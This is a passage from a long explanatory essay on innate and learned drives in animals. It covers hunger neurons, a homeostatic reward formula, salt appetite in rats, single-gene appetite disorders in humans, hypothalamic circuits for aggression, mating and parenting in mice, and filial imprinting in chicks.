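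Adult mice also need these cells. Luquet, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*, selectively killed them with a toxin, and the mice stopped eating. *Starvation after AgRP neuron ablation is independent of melanocortin signaling* (2008) reports that adult mice without the cells starved within a week. But when Luquet and colleagues killed the cells in newborn mice, the animals grew up to eat almost normally. Some connections from AgRP neurons don't form until about a week after birth, so a very young brain may still develop another way of controlling feeding. Mice that lack the genes for both AgRP and NPY also eat more or less normally. The genome evidently provides for eating even when some of the usual parts are missing.

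### How hunger makes a mouse eat

In *Sensory Detection of Food Rapidly Modulates Arcuate Feeding Circuits* (2015), Chen, Lin and colleagues recorded AgRP neurons in awake mice and found that their activity fell as soon as a hungry mouse detected food, before it took a bite. The size of the fall depended on how tasty the food was and how hungry the mouse was. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) distinguished this quick, short-lived fall from a slower, lasting one that depends on the calories the mouse takes in.

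AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, become less active within seconds when a mouse detects a cue it has learned to associate with food. Learning therefore affects the activity of these neurons as well as the behavior of a hungry animal.

AgRP neurons go quiet at the start of a meal but can still cause the animal to eat it, evidently because the effect of their firing outlasts the firing itself. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped and offered them food. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after a night without food, and every mouse did so on its first trial. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes the lasting effect to NPY. By contrast, mice stop drinking or taking salt when researchers stop stimulating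 the neurons for thirst or salt appetite.

Hunger could make an animal eat by being unpleasant or by making food more rewarding. In 2015 Nicholas Betley and colleagues found evidence that it is unpleasant. They gave well-fed mice two flavoured gels without calories and stimulated the AgRP neurons while the mice ate one of them. The mice came to prefer the other flavour. Hungry mice came to prefer a flavour they had eaten while the researchers silenced these neurons. The review *Obesity* contrasts this with evidence that AgRP activity is strongly rewarding as long as food is available.

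*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. The researchers activated AgRP neurons in mice and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. Dopamine did not rise overall when no food was present, but it rose much more than usual when the mice received food. The response to a plastic tube did not increase, and the response to cocaine shrank. Hunger could therefore be unpleasant in itself and still make eating more rewarding.

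AgRP neurons don't connect directly to the dopamine cells. Bacharach and colleagues found that the neurons influence these cells through another part of the hypothalamus, and that activating the neurons cut the rate of inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine cells by 53%. When the researchers silenced the dopamine cells for only the first five minutes after food arrived, the mice ate less over the next half hour, but silencing the cells from the tenth to the fifteenth minute made no difference. Silencing the cells only as a mouse approached food did not change how often it approached, but the mouse ate less.

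The dopamine response also depended on experience. AgRP activity increased the response only modestly when the mice first encountered chocolate-flavoured pellets, but substantially once they had eaten them. The work is recent and was done in adult mice, but it suggests how a single want can combine innate and learned parts. The connection that lets hunger amplify the reward from food may be innate, while the mouse learns that the pellets are food.

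### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the idea that need determines reward into a formula. They describe the state of the body by a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each of which has a set point, the level at which the body works best. The drive D is the distance of the whole state from its set points:

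D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine how steeply the drive grows with distance. The reward from an outcome that changes the body's state by K is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only need, its set point is 10, n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square of the distance from 10. For a hungry animal at 4, a snack that adds 2 units reduces the drive from 36 to 16, a reward of 20. For an animal at 8, the same snack reduces the drive from 4 to 0, a reward of 4. For an animal already at 10, it raises the drive from 0 to 4, so eating it is slightly unpleasant. The hungrier animal gets the larger reward because n is larger than m. If n and m were equal, the reward would be 2 for both animals below the set point.

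Under the formula, one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the hungry animal is also 6 units short of water, eating the snack lowers the drive from about 50.9 to 39.4, so the reward is about 11.5 instead of 20. Keramati and Gutkin cite the finding that hunger reduces sexual behaviour as an example.

They also prove that an animal maximising this kind of reward will keep its body close to the set points if it values later rewards less than immediate ones. Otherwise, it could starve itself and then eat its way back with no overall loss of reward. It would lose 32 units of reward by going from 8 down to 4, and gain 32 by returning to 8. If it values the later reward at only 90% of an immediate one, it ends up 3.2 units worse off.

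Food takes a long time to digest, yet dopamine cells respond to it at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce a bodily need. They cite an experiment in which thirsty birds learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it to the stomach. Both routes relieved thirst equally well, so relieving thirst was not enough to reinforce the pecking. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness leads the brain to overestimate its food value.

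The theory identifies which parts of hunger could be innate or learned, but it doesn't determine how much of hunger is innate. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets the parameters n and m and the set points. The estimate of what a food will do for the body could come from evolution, learning, or both.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a drive could make an animal want something it had learned to dislike. They fitted 12 rats with a tube that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, the rat received a pulse of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a pulse of sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing.

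The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. The salt itself made them gape, a sign of disgust in rats.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state none of them had been in before. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever slid out, the rats went to it at once and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the spot before the lever appeared. More than 80% of the rats also made the tongue movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant.

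The rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, and their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, so they had not become keener on levers in general. When the researchers gave them the salt again later that day, the rats now showed signs of liking it. Once their sodium had returned to normal, they again found the salt lever partly repulsive, although they had not tasted the 9% salt solution since the day of the test.

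A stored learned value can't explain why the rats approached the lever the first time. Under the reward-prediction-error rule, if every pulse of salt has a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the expected value V is very close to −1 after 50 pulses. V can change only after the rat receives a different reward, but the rats approached the lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. The rule predicts that they would avoid the lever at first and come to like it over several more pulses.

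Robinson and Berridge conclude that, besides a value, the rats had stored the fact that the lever predicts a salty taste. When the lever appeared, their brains combined this memory with the body's current state. Keramati and Gutkin's formula can accommodate this if the lever leads the brain to predict salt. If drive is again the square of the distance from the set point, an amount of salt that takes a well-supplied rat from its set point to 3 units above it has a reward of −9. For a rat 5 units below its set point, the same salt reduces the drive from 25 to 4, a reward of 21. The lever's value therefore changes from negative to positive without the rat learning anything new about the lever.

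Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, it adds log κ to the learned value, where κ represents the animal's current state and is 1 if that state has not changed since training. A κ of 10 raises a learned value of −1 to about 1.3. But the same κ would give the meaningless lever a value of 2.3, and the rats ignored that lever. κ must therefore depend on what the lever predicts, which again requires the rat to remember the taste.

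Robinson and Berridge note, however, that in other experiments newly salt-deficient rats often failed to choose an action that would get them salt until they had tasted it again. An animal may be able to revalue a signal at once but not an action it has learned. In their own experiment, the earlier training with sugar may also have made it easier for the rats to treat a lever as attractive.

Dopamine's role in salt appetite is uncertain too. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the response of dopamine cells to salt depended on whether the animal was short of sodium, but blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce salt appetite. Bacharach and colleagues found that blocking dopamine receptors in the same region reduced the eating that AgRP neurons cause. Hunger and salt appetite may therefore influence behaviour through partly different pathways.

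The experiment is unusually good evidence for a prespecified drive, because the rats could not have learned from experience that salt is good when sodium is low. They did have to learn to connect the lever with salt. Wild elephants in Kenya reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke to a mountain where they have eaten salty rock before. Elephants don't inherit a connection between smoke and salt, but one that has learned it can follow the smell whenever it needs salt.

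A medical case from 1940 suggests that humans have a similar drive. A small boy's adrenal glands did not work, so he lost too much sodium in his urine. He ate salt by the spoonful, though he first had to learn which substance in the kitchen was salt. "Salt" was one of his first words. He died after about a week in hospital on an ordinary diet, before his doctors understood why he needed so much salt.

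### Single genes that change human appetite

In humans, rare mutations affect the same system as AgRP neurons. In 1997 researchers at Cambridge described two severely obese young cousins who made almost no leptin. Both had been a normal weight at birth but were constantly hungry afterwards. The older, a nine-year-old girl, began daily leptin injections and lost about 16 kilograms in a year, mainly because she ate less.

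Sadaf Farooqi's group at Cambridge later scanned the brains of two young people with the same condition while they looked at pictures of food. Before treatment, food they liked made them want to eat even just after a meal, and the more they liked it, the more active the nucleus accumbens was. After a week of leptin, both were true only when they had not eaten. They still knew which foods they liked, but leptin had changed when those learned preferences made them want to eat.

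Mutations in the MC4R gene are more common and account for up to about 5% of severe obesity that begins in childhood. They also seem to affect a person's appetite for fat and sugar, though genes don't specify a taste for particular dishes. Farooqi's group served volunteers three versions of chicken korma that looked and tasted alike but differed in fat content. People with MC4R mutations ate nearly twice as much of the fattiest version as lean volunteers did. They also liked the sweetest of three desserts less than the other volunteers did.

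Setmelanotide, a drug that activates MC4R, can help people whose own signals to the receptor are missing. In trials published in 2020, 8 of 10 people with POMC deficiency and 5 of 11 with faulty leptin receptors lost at least a tenth of their weight in about a year. The trials were small and had no separate placebo group, but the patients' weight had been very hard to control. The results show that changing one signal can greatly alter how much a person wants to eat, but because few people have these mutations, they don't establish that ordinary differences in appetite come from single genes.

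In 2025 John Tadross and colleagues published an atlas of the human hypothalamus based on more than 400,000 cells. Many types of neuron had a close counterpart in mice, but the matching cells did not always carry the same receptors. A drug may therefore act on different cells in the two species, even if both have a similar hunger circuit.

Drugs such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, which imitate hormones that the gut releases after a meal, reduce hunger and preoccupation with food in many people. In a 2025 case report, researchers recorded from electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of a patient taking tirzepatide. For the first few months, the patient had almost no intrusive thoughts about food, and a pattern of activity that had accompanied such thoughts in other patients was largely absent. Both returned after about five months. A single case can't establish that the drug caused the change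 or that its effect usually wears off, but this one suggests that a signal from the gut may influence thoughts about particular foods, which depend on learning.

### What experience adds to hunger

Newborns already respond differently to sweet and bitter tastes, but most of what people like to eat depends on experience. One way people and other animals learn to like a food is through its effects after they swallow it. In experiments by the psychologist Anthony Sclafani and others, rats drank flavoured water while a tube delivered sugar to the stomach. They came to prefer that flavour to one they had drunk while the tube delivered plain water. The rats could not taste the sugar in the stomach, so they must have learned to like the flavour through some signal from the gut. Sickness after a meal can make them dislike a flavour instead.

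Other people influence what a person learns to like. Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied a Mexican village where nearly everyone ate chilli. Young children disliked its burn, but most came to enjoy it as they grew up eating with their families. The village's dogs and pigs ate scraps flavoured with chilli every day but showed no liking for it. Eating chilli often was evidently not enough to make the animals like it, so the children may have learned to enjoy it partly because the people around them did.

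An animal can also learn where to eat from a fall in hunger. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, researchers silenced the AgRP neurons of hungry mice in a particular place. The mice later ate more there, even though they had received no food there during training. Stimulating the neurons before the visit and stopping during it had the same effect, but stimulating them throughout the visit did not. The mice seem to have learned from the drop in AgRP activity, which normally happens when food appears.

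Learned signals can start a meal even when the body is not short of energy. In 1983 the psychologist Harvey Weingarten fed hungry rats after a light and sound, and later found that the same signal made them eat when they were full. Remembering the last meal probably also helps people decide when to eat. Rozin and colleagues offered lunch to two men with severe amnesia, who could not remember having just eaten. Both usually ate a second lunch soon after the first and often started a third, so fullness alone did not stop them.

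Some animals even have to learn that eating relieves hunger. Newly hatched chicks peck at small objects whether or not they are short of food, since they can live on the remains of the yolk for their first few days. Jerry Hogan found that hunger began to control their pecking only after they had pecked at things and swallowed them. Pecking and the need for food are both innate, but the chick has to learn that pecking can meet that need.

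## Mating, aggression and parenting in mice

Mating, fighting and caring for young are harder for a genome to specify than eating, because the mouse has to direct each of them at the right animal, whereas almost any food will satisfy its hunger. A male gains nothing by mounting a rival or killing his own pups. Researchers can now trigger all three behaviours by activating small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, so they can study separately whether a behaviour is innate and whether the choice of target is innate too.

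### Switching neurons on and off with light

Researchers use optogenetics to control chosen neurons in a living animal with light. They inject a harmless virus into a small area of the brain, where it delivers the gene for channelrhodopsin, a protein that forms a channel in the cell's outer membrane. Blue light from an implanted optical fibre opens the channel, positively charged ions flow in, and the neuron fires. To reach only one type of cell, researchers usually breed mice in which only that type makes the enzyme Cre, and design the viral gene to work only where Cre is present. To silence neurons, they use a channel that lets in negatively charged chloride ions, which makes firing less likely. Some of these channels open in response to light and others to a drug.

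Older experiments used electric current to trigger attacks in rats, cats and monkeys. But current also activates nerve fibres that only pass through the stimulated area. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*, this is a particular problem in mice, whose main attack area is less than a millimetre long and about a quarter the volume of the same area in rats.

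### Aggression

That area is the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, or VMHvl. Lin, Boyle and colleagues, in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011), stimulated it with light in male mice. The males launched a coordinated attack if there was an intruder in the cage, but when alone they did little except sometimes explore more. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, yet 11 of 16 attacked them within about five seconds of the light coming on. Six of 10 attacked a motionless anaesthetised mouse, and all attacked one that the researchers moved. Two of 8 even attacked an inflated glove when it was still, and 6 of 8 attacked it when it moved.

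The males needed a target, so the stimulation seems to produce an urge to attack rather than a fixed series of movements. These cells also contribute to the urge when it arises naturally. When the researchers silenced the area with a drug-operated channel, males fought less, and a quarter started no fights. Their aggression had returned eight days later, and a second dose reduced it again.

Mating suppressed the attacks. Before a male mounted a female, the light made him attack her in more than 80% of trials. During intercourse the same light often had no effect, though light four times as strong made 5 of 7 males attack. After ejaculation, light at the original strength worked as well as it had before mounting. Recordings suggest a reason, since 14 of the 18 neurons that responded to males but not females fired below their resting rate when the mouse met a female.

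Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable control of mounting and attack by Esr1+ neurons*, narrowed the effect down to cells with oestrogen receptor 1 (Esr1), a protein through which the hormone oestrogen acts. Stimulating these cells with weak light made males sniff and mount intruders of either sex, and stronger light made them attack, sometimes within the same encounter. Later experiments made it less likely that one group of cells controls both sex and violence. Males usually produce ultrasonic calls when they mount a female, but they mounted silently when researchers stimulated VMHvl, and silent mounting is probably a mild form of aggression.

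Some male mice will learn a task to get a chance to attack another male. Silencing VMHvl, an area of the hypothalamus, makes them seek fights less, and stimulating it makes them seek fights sooner. Aggression has features of a drive, because the chance to fight can reward an action that the genome didn't specify. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* reports that activity in this area tracks a lasting aggressive state that, like hunger, varies in strength.

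### How males learn whom to fight

The males in Lin's experiment were sexually experienced, so their reactions to males and females could have depended on earlier encounters. *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex* (Remedios, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) tested this by watching Esr1 neurons in VMHvl through a tiny microscope while males gained their first adult social experience. The males had grown up with their brothers but then lived alone for at least four weeks.

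On the first day, the males mounted and attacked very little, and many of the same neurons responded to both sexes. Over three days, as the males began to mount and fight, the patterns of activity in response to males and females became distinct. The correlation between them fell almost to zero, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. By then, a computer program could identify the intruder's sex from the neurons' activity with nearly 100% accuracy within three seconds of its arrival. Two of the seven males never developed separate patterns, and neither mounted or fought.

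When the researchers held each intruder by the tail, so that the resident could sniff it but not mount or attack it, the patterns still overlapped after three days. They separated once the residents could interact freely with the intruders. In another test, four inexperienced males each spent 30 minutes with a female, and all four attacked a male the next day. None of eight males without this experience attacked during a 30-minute encounter.

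The males that had met only a female can't have learned to attack males by fighting them. Sexual experience seems to release a response that the genome largely specifies, or to help direct it at the right sex. Remedios and colleagues suggest that the circuits for mounting and attack may be hardwired, while experience connects them to suitable targets. But they studied few animals and couldn't tell whether the learning happened in VMHvl or in another area that sends it signals. If it happens elsewhere, it fits Byrnes's division between learning and steering subsystems quite well. If it happens in VMHvl, part of the steering subsystem learns more about the outside world than a simple version of his account would suggest.

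Living in a group can also keep male mice from attacking. In 2017, Nirao Shah's group found that stimulating neurons in the same region made males that lived alone attack, but not group-housed males that had entered another male's territory. The group-housed males did attack if the researchers had disabled their ability to sense pheromones, the chemical signals animals give off. Popular Science's *Scientists know how to make mice angry* reports that group housing also reduces aggression in flies and fish.

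### Mating and the timing of hormones

Circuits for mating are concentrated in the medial preoptic area, near the front of the hypothalamus. Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, stimulated inhibitory neurons there that carry Esr1. Males then mounted other mice and even three-dimensional dummies, relying on touch rather than sight. At least while these neurons are active, contact with a body of roughly the right shape can be enough to trigger mounting, so the circuit doesn't need a detailed innate picture of a female.

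Both sexes seem to have much of the same circuitry. Stimulating the preoptic area can make females mount and males carry pups back to the nest. The sexes differ in how readily each behaviour occurs, and hormones account for much of that difference.

Hormones act at two main stages. Around birth, a male mouse's testes release a surge of testosterone, much of which his brain converts into oestrogen. The oestrogen affects which brain cells survive and how they connect. Hormone levels then stay low until puberty, when the hypothalamus begins to signal the pituitary gland in regular pulses. The pituitary stimulates the testes or ovaries to release hormones, which act on receptors in the hypothalamus, including Esr1. Male rodents castrated before puberty show little sexual behaviour as adults, but giving them testosterone can restore much of it.

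The hormones of puberty also help shape the brain. Cheryl Sisk and her colleagues found that male hamsters that went through adolescence without testosterone mated less as adults than other males, even when both groups then received the hormone. Puberty may therefore be a second sensitive period, in which the brain responds to a hormone the body makes rather than to a particular experience.

A drive that first appears at puberty can still be innate. Testosterone contains no information about what a female is like or what mating achieves, so an animal doesn't learn to want sex by being exposed to it. The genome specifies the receptors, which cells carry them and roughly when the hormone arrives. Experience can still affect the outcome, as it did for the males in Remedios's study. They were adults with working testes but rarely mounted on their first day of testing.

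A female's drive to mate can change within days. *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes a group of VMHvl cells whose connections to one nearby area are most numerous during oestrus, the fertile stage of the cycle. Silencing these cells greatly reduced the posture with which a female accepts a male but did not change her care of pups. Researchers routinely use hormones to control this state. Remedios and colleagues, for example, used females without ovaries and injected them with oestrogen and progesterone to make them receptive on the day of the test.

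In a doctoral thesis, Liu (2024) identified two types of VMHvl cell in female mice, one controlling mating and the other aggression. As virgins became mothers, the aggression cells became more responsive to other mice, and the females' behaviour shifted from mating to fighting. Other researchers found that stimulating Esr1 cells in this area made nursing females attack but had no such effect in virgins. The effect of stimulating the same group of hypothalamic cells can therefore depend on the animal's stage of life.

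### From killing pups to caring for them

Virgin male laboratory mice usually attack pups, but fathers care for them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tested males at different times after mating. At 10 to 12 days, males still attacked pups. By days 17 to 20, shortly before their own litter was born, none attacked and about half cared for pups. By days 25 to 27, all the males cared for pups.

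Male mice can stop killing pups after they mate. In 1990 Glenn Perrigo and colleagues kept mated males under artificial days that were shorter or longer than normal. The males with shorter days stopped killing pups sooner, so the change seemed to depend on the number of light-dark cycles since mating rather than the number of hours. Natural selection could favour such a timer because it spares a male's own young without his having to recognise them or understand that mating leads to pups.

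Virgin male mice already have the circuits for parental care. Wu and colleagues bred males that lacked a protein needed to detect pheromones with the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose. Virgin males without the protein attacked pups much less than normal virgin males did, and many of them built nests, retrieved pups and groomed them. Pheromones from pups evidently trigger aggression in normal virgin males and suppress their parental behaviour.

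To find the cells involved, the researchers looked for a gene that neurons switch on when active. In the medial preoptic area, many of the cells active during care made galanin, a small signalling molecule. The researchers then used a virus to kill about 60% of the galanin cells. Virgin females that lost more than half of these cells stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. Among males that had mated, 2 of 14 with heavy losses cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 normal males. Killing a similar share of a different cell type in the same area had no such effect.

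Stimulating the galanin cells with light in virgin males had the opposite effect. The males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only 2 of 18 with it, and they often groomed the pups instead. The cells also affect mating, since killing them made males slower to mount females. Fathers and nursing mothers that had lost many galanin cells neglected pups but did not attack them, so mating or motherhood must also suppress aggression by some means other than these cells.

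Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found that different galanin cells contribute to different parts of parenting. Cells that signal to a brainstem area involved in movement promote grooming of pups. Others connect to an area rich in dopamine cells, and stimulating that connection made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups. A third group makes mice less interested in other adults. The genome seems to supply both ready-made actions and a motivation to be near pups, and that motivation could reinforce whatever the parent learns to do to reach them.

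### What females learn from mothers

In rats, experience and hormones can evidently lead to much the same parental behaviour. Virgin females avoid pups at first, but begin to look after them after continuous exposure or after researchers give the females the hormones of late pregnancy and birth.

Experience also affects parenting in mice. Wu and colleagues describe virgin females as spontaneously maternal, but in 2015 Bianca Jones Marlin, Robert Froemke and colleagues found that most inexperienced virgins did not retrieve pups from outside the nest. The results may differ because the laboratories housed or tested the females differently. After living with a mother and her litter, many of the virgins in Marlin's study began to retrieve pups. They started sooner if the researchers gave them oxytocin, a hormone that the hypothalamus releases during birth and nursing, or stimulated the cells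 that make it.

Lost pups make ultrasonic cries, and neurons in the left auditory cortex responded to these more reliably in experienced females. Silencing the left auditory cortex, but not the right, impaired pup retrieval. The females seem to have an innate tendency to care for pups and an innate signal that assists learning, but recognising the cries well requires learning in the cortex.

Ioana Carcea and colleagues (2021) filmed virgin female mice living with mothers. The mothers often herded the virgins towards the nest, which activated the virgins' oxytocin neurons. Virgins could also learn to retrieve pups by watching a mother through a clear barrier, but not through an opaque one. This is social learning of a behaviour that many people would call maternal instinct. It is hard to say how much of the skill the virgins learned and how much they already had but weren't yet inclined to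 use.

### A cross between two species of deer mouse

Two closely related species of deer mouse show that genes can also change how much care parents give. Oldfield mice are monogamous, and both parents look after the young. North American deer mice are promiscuous, and the parents, especially the fathers, give less care. In 2017 Andrés Bendesky, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues had parents of one species raise pups of the other. The pups grew up to care for their own young as their biological parents did, so they had not learned this behavior from their foster parents.

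The researchers then crossed the species and bred the hybrids with one another. Each grandchild inherited a different mixture of the two genomes, so the researchers could test whether animals with a given stretch of DNA from one species were better parents. They found 12 regions of the genome associated with parental care, eight of which affected only one sex. Some regions were linked to several kinds of care and others to just one, such as nest building.

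One region of the genome linked to nest building contained the gene for vasopressin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain. The promiscuous species had more vasopressin in the hypothalamus and built poorer nests. Giving vasopressin to oldfield mice made them build less but didn't reduce other kinds of care. In ordinary laboratory mice, activating vasopressin cells in the hypothalamus also reduced nest building.

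The cross is strong evidence that evolution can adjust parts of parenting separately, and in one sex without the other, but weaker evidence about how the genes do this. A vasopressin difference might make nest building less rewarding, make the nest seem good enough sooner, or affect the movements themselves. Most of the 12 regions contain many genes, and the researchers didn't identify the responsible gene in each.

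### The need for company

Mice also seem to have a drive for company in general. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sisters for up to five days. When reunited, the mice spent more time together than they had before the separation, and the increase was larger after longer separations. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. The effect appeared in all six strains the researchers tested but varied greatly in strength, which suggests that genes influence it.

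Liu and colleagues found neurons in the preoptic area that were active while a mouse was alone and fell quiet as soon as it had company. Stimulating these neurons made mice that lived in a group seek more contact. The mice interacted more even when the stimulation ended before they met, much as AgRP neurons can cause eating after they stop firing. The mice avoided a chamber where the neurons were active, so this activity is probably unpleasant. Silencing the neurons reduced the mice's interest in company after isolation.

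A second group of neurons became active when the mice were reunited and inhibited many of the first. Mice preferred a chamber where researchers stimulated these neurons, and isolated mice sought less contact during the stimulation. Dopamine also rose in the nucleus accumbens when the mice met. This resembles hunger, which also has separate cells for need and satisfaction. The two drives interact, since isolated mice lost weight and stimulating one connection from the neurons active during isolation reduced eating.

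These mice detected company largely by touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider behaved as if they were alone. Isolated mice of the most sociable strain preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after 30 trips through the cloth tunnel they sought less contact with another mouse. The cloth silenced more than 90% of the isolation neurons that the researchers recorded. The genome may therefore specify a need for gentle touch, which other mice normally provide.

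The experiments don't establish that the drive is wholly innate. The mice had grown up together, and mice raised alone might not have missed company in the same way. A less sociable strain showed no preference for the cloth, so touch may matter less to some mice. The experiments also used only adult females. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (Zhao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) found that the role of preoptic neurons after isolation depends on the animal's sex and on whom it meets.

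### How far this applies to humans

All vertebrates have a hypothalamus, and its structure is similar in humans and mice. Medical Xpress' *Researchers discover the seat of sex and violence in the brain* (2014) suggests that the work on mouse aggression may therefore be relevant to people. But similar anatomy alone can't show that a particular group of cells has the same function in both species, and there is little direct evidence from humans.

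In 1969 the neurologists Alexander Reeves and Fred Plum described a young woman with a tumour in the ventromedial hypothalamus who ate excessively and had violent rages. Her case seems to conflict with the finding that silencing VMHvl makes mice less aggressive, but the tumour also damaged neighbouring cells and passing fibres, which might explain the difference. In 2002 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues reported that a patient with Parkinson's disease suddenly became aggressive when surgeons tested an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus. This suggests that the human hypothalamus can produce aggression too, though the electrode wasn't in the area that triggers attack in mice.

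Hormones also change when men become fathers. Lee Gettler and colleagues followed 624 men in the Philippines for about four and a half years. Testosterone fell more in those who became fathers than in those who stayed single and childless, and it was lowest in fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare. The change may depend on how a society expects fathers to behave. In Tanzania, Martin Muller and colleagues found that fathers had lower testosterone than childless men among the Hadza, foragers whose men do a good deal of childcare, but not among the neighbouring Datoga, herders whose men do very little.

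Culture has a much larger influence on mating, aggression and parenting in people than researchers have found in mice. Parents choose their children's spouses in some societies and have little say in others. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that homicide was more than ten times as common in medieval England as it is today, and the genome can't have changed enough since then to explain the fall. In many Pacific island societies, families routinely give a child to relatives or friends to raise, and the new parents become attached to the child without having gone through the hormonal changes that prepare parents for a birth.

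## Imprinting in chicks

Attachment to a parent, like mating and fighting, requires a suitable target, and a chick has only a few days to find one. Its genome can't specify the particular hen that will look after it. Instead, the chick becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching, a process called filial imprinting. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* credits Douglas Spalding with the original description, but Konrad Lorenz made it famous. In 1935 Lorenz argued that imprinting differs from ordinary learning because it happens only during a short period early in life and can't be reversed. Later experiments confirmed that the period is short but found that chicks can change their attachment.

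In the laboratory, chicks imprint on red boxes, blue cylinders, coloured balls and pictures on computer screens. They follow the object and will work to see it. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes an experiment in which chicks saw either a red or a yellow stimulus and could then press a pedal to choose a colour. After an hour of exposure, they chose the colour they had seen. Imprinting requires only exposure, without food or warmth as a reward, so seeing the object had evidently become rewarding in itself.

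After only 15 minutes of exposure, however, the chicks pressed for the other colour. Patrick Bateson explained this with a model in which the chick's liking for both the familiar object and slightly different ones grows during exposure. The chick also gets better at noticing differences, so fewer things count as only slightly different, and it eventually prefers the familiar object. The brief interest in novelty could help a chick learn what its mother looks like from several angles.

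Researchers usually measure imprinting by letting a chick choose between the training object and a new one. The preference score is

P = 100 × F / (F + N)

where F is how far the chick moves towards the familiar object and N is how far it moves towards the new one. A chick with no preference scores 50, and one that runs 30 metres towards the familiar object and 10 towards the new one scores 75. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that 15 minutes with a rotating, brightly lit box or cylinder produced a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour's training produced a similar score but a sturdier preference. When chicks spent half an hour with the other object the next day, the preference weakened in those with 15 minutes of training but not in those with an hour.

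### Learning one object and preferring a kind of object

Chicks store what they learn about the object in the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a small part of the forebrain that roughly corresponds to association areas of the mammalian cortex. Removing the IMM from both sides of the brain before training prevents imprinting. Researchers have also created a preference by stimulating the IMM with bursts of electrical pulses. Some chicks received 1.5 bursts per second and others 4.5, for five hours in total. When the chicks later saw two flashing lights, they approached the one that flashed at the rate of their own stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

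In 1984 Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe compared several experiments in which researchers had damaged the IMM. Chicks trained on an artificial object, such as a coloured box, lost their preference for it, but those trained on a stuffed jungle fowl, the presumed ancestor of the domestic chicken, kept part of theirs. Something outside the IMM was evidently attracting them to the fowl.

Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis then studied this attraction in chicks that had never seen a hen. Chicks raised in the dark came to prefer the stuffed fowl without any training on it. When the researchers took the fowl apart and rearranged it, they found that the head and neck mattered most, and later work narrowed this to the arrangement of facial features. The chicks also approached a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator, so the preference isn't specific to hens.

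The preference doesn't appear if a chick is left undisturbed in a dark incubator. It develops after mild stimulation, such as handling, light or a hen's call, between about 10 and 40 hours after hatching. It is still innate in the sense used here, because being picked up can't teach a chick what a face looks like. We can't assume the same of every early preference, because Gottlieb's ducklings needed to hear their own calls inside the egg.

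Drugs also affect the learned preference and the innate one differently. A toxin that depletes noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, impairs imprinting at a dose that does not abolish the attraction to the fowl. *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* found that chicks injected in the egg with valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, had weaker innate social preferences but still imprinted on artificial objects about as well as the 26 untreated chicks. The two processes must therefore depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

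### Attraction to things that move like animals

Chicks are also innately attracted to certain kinds of movement. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues showed newly hatched chicks only points of light that marked the joints of a walking animal. The chicks preferred these to points that moved in other ways, even when the animal was a cat. In another experiment, chicks saw one object start moving by itself and hit another, which then moved. They preferred the object that had started by itself. Chicks are also attracted to objects that speed up or slow down spontaneously and to objects that move lengthwise.

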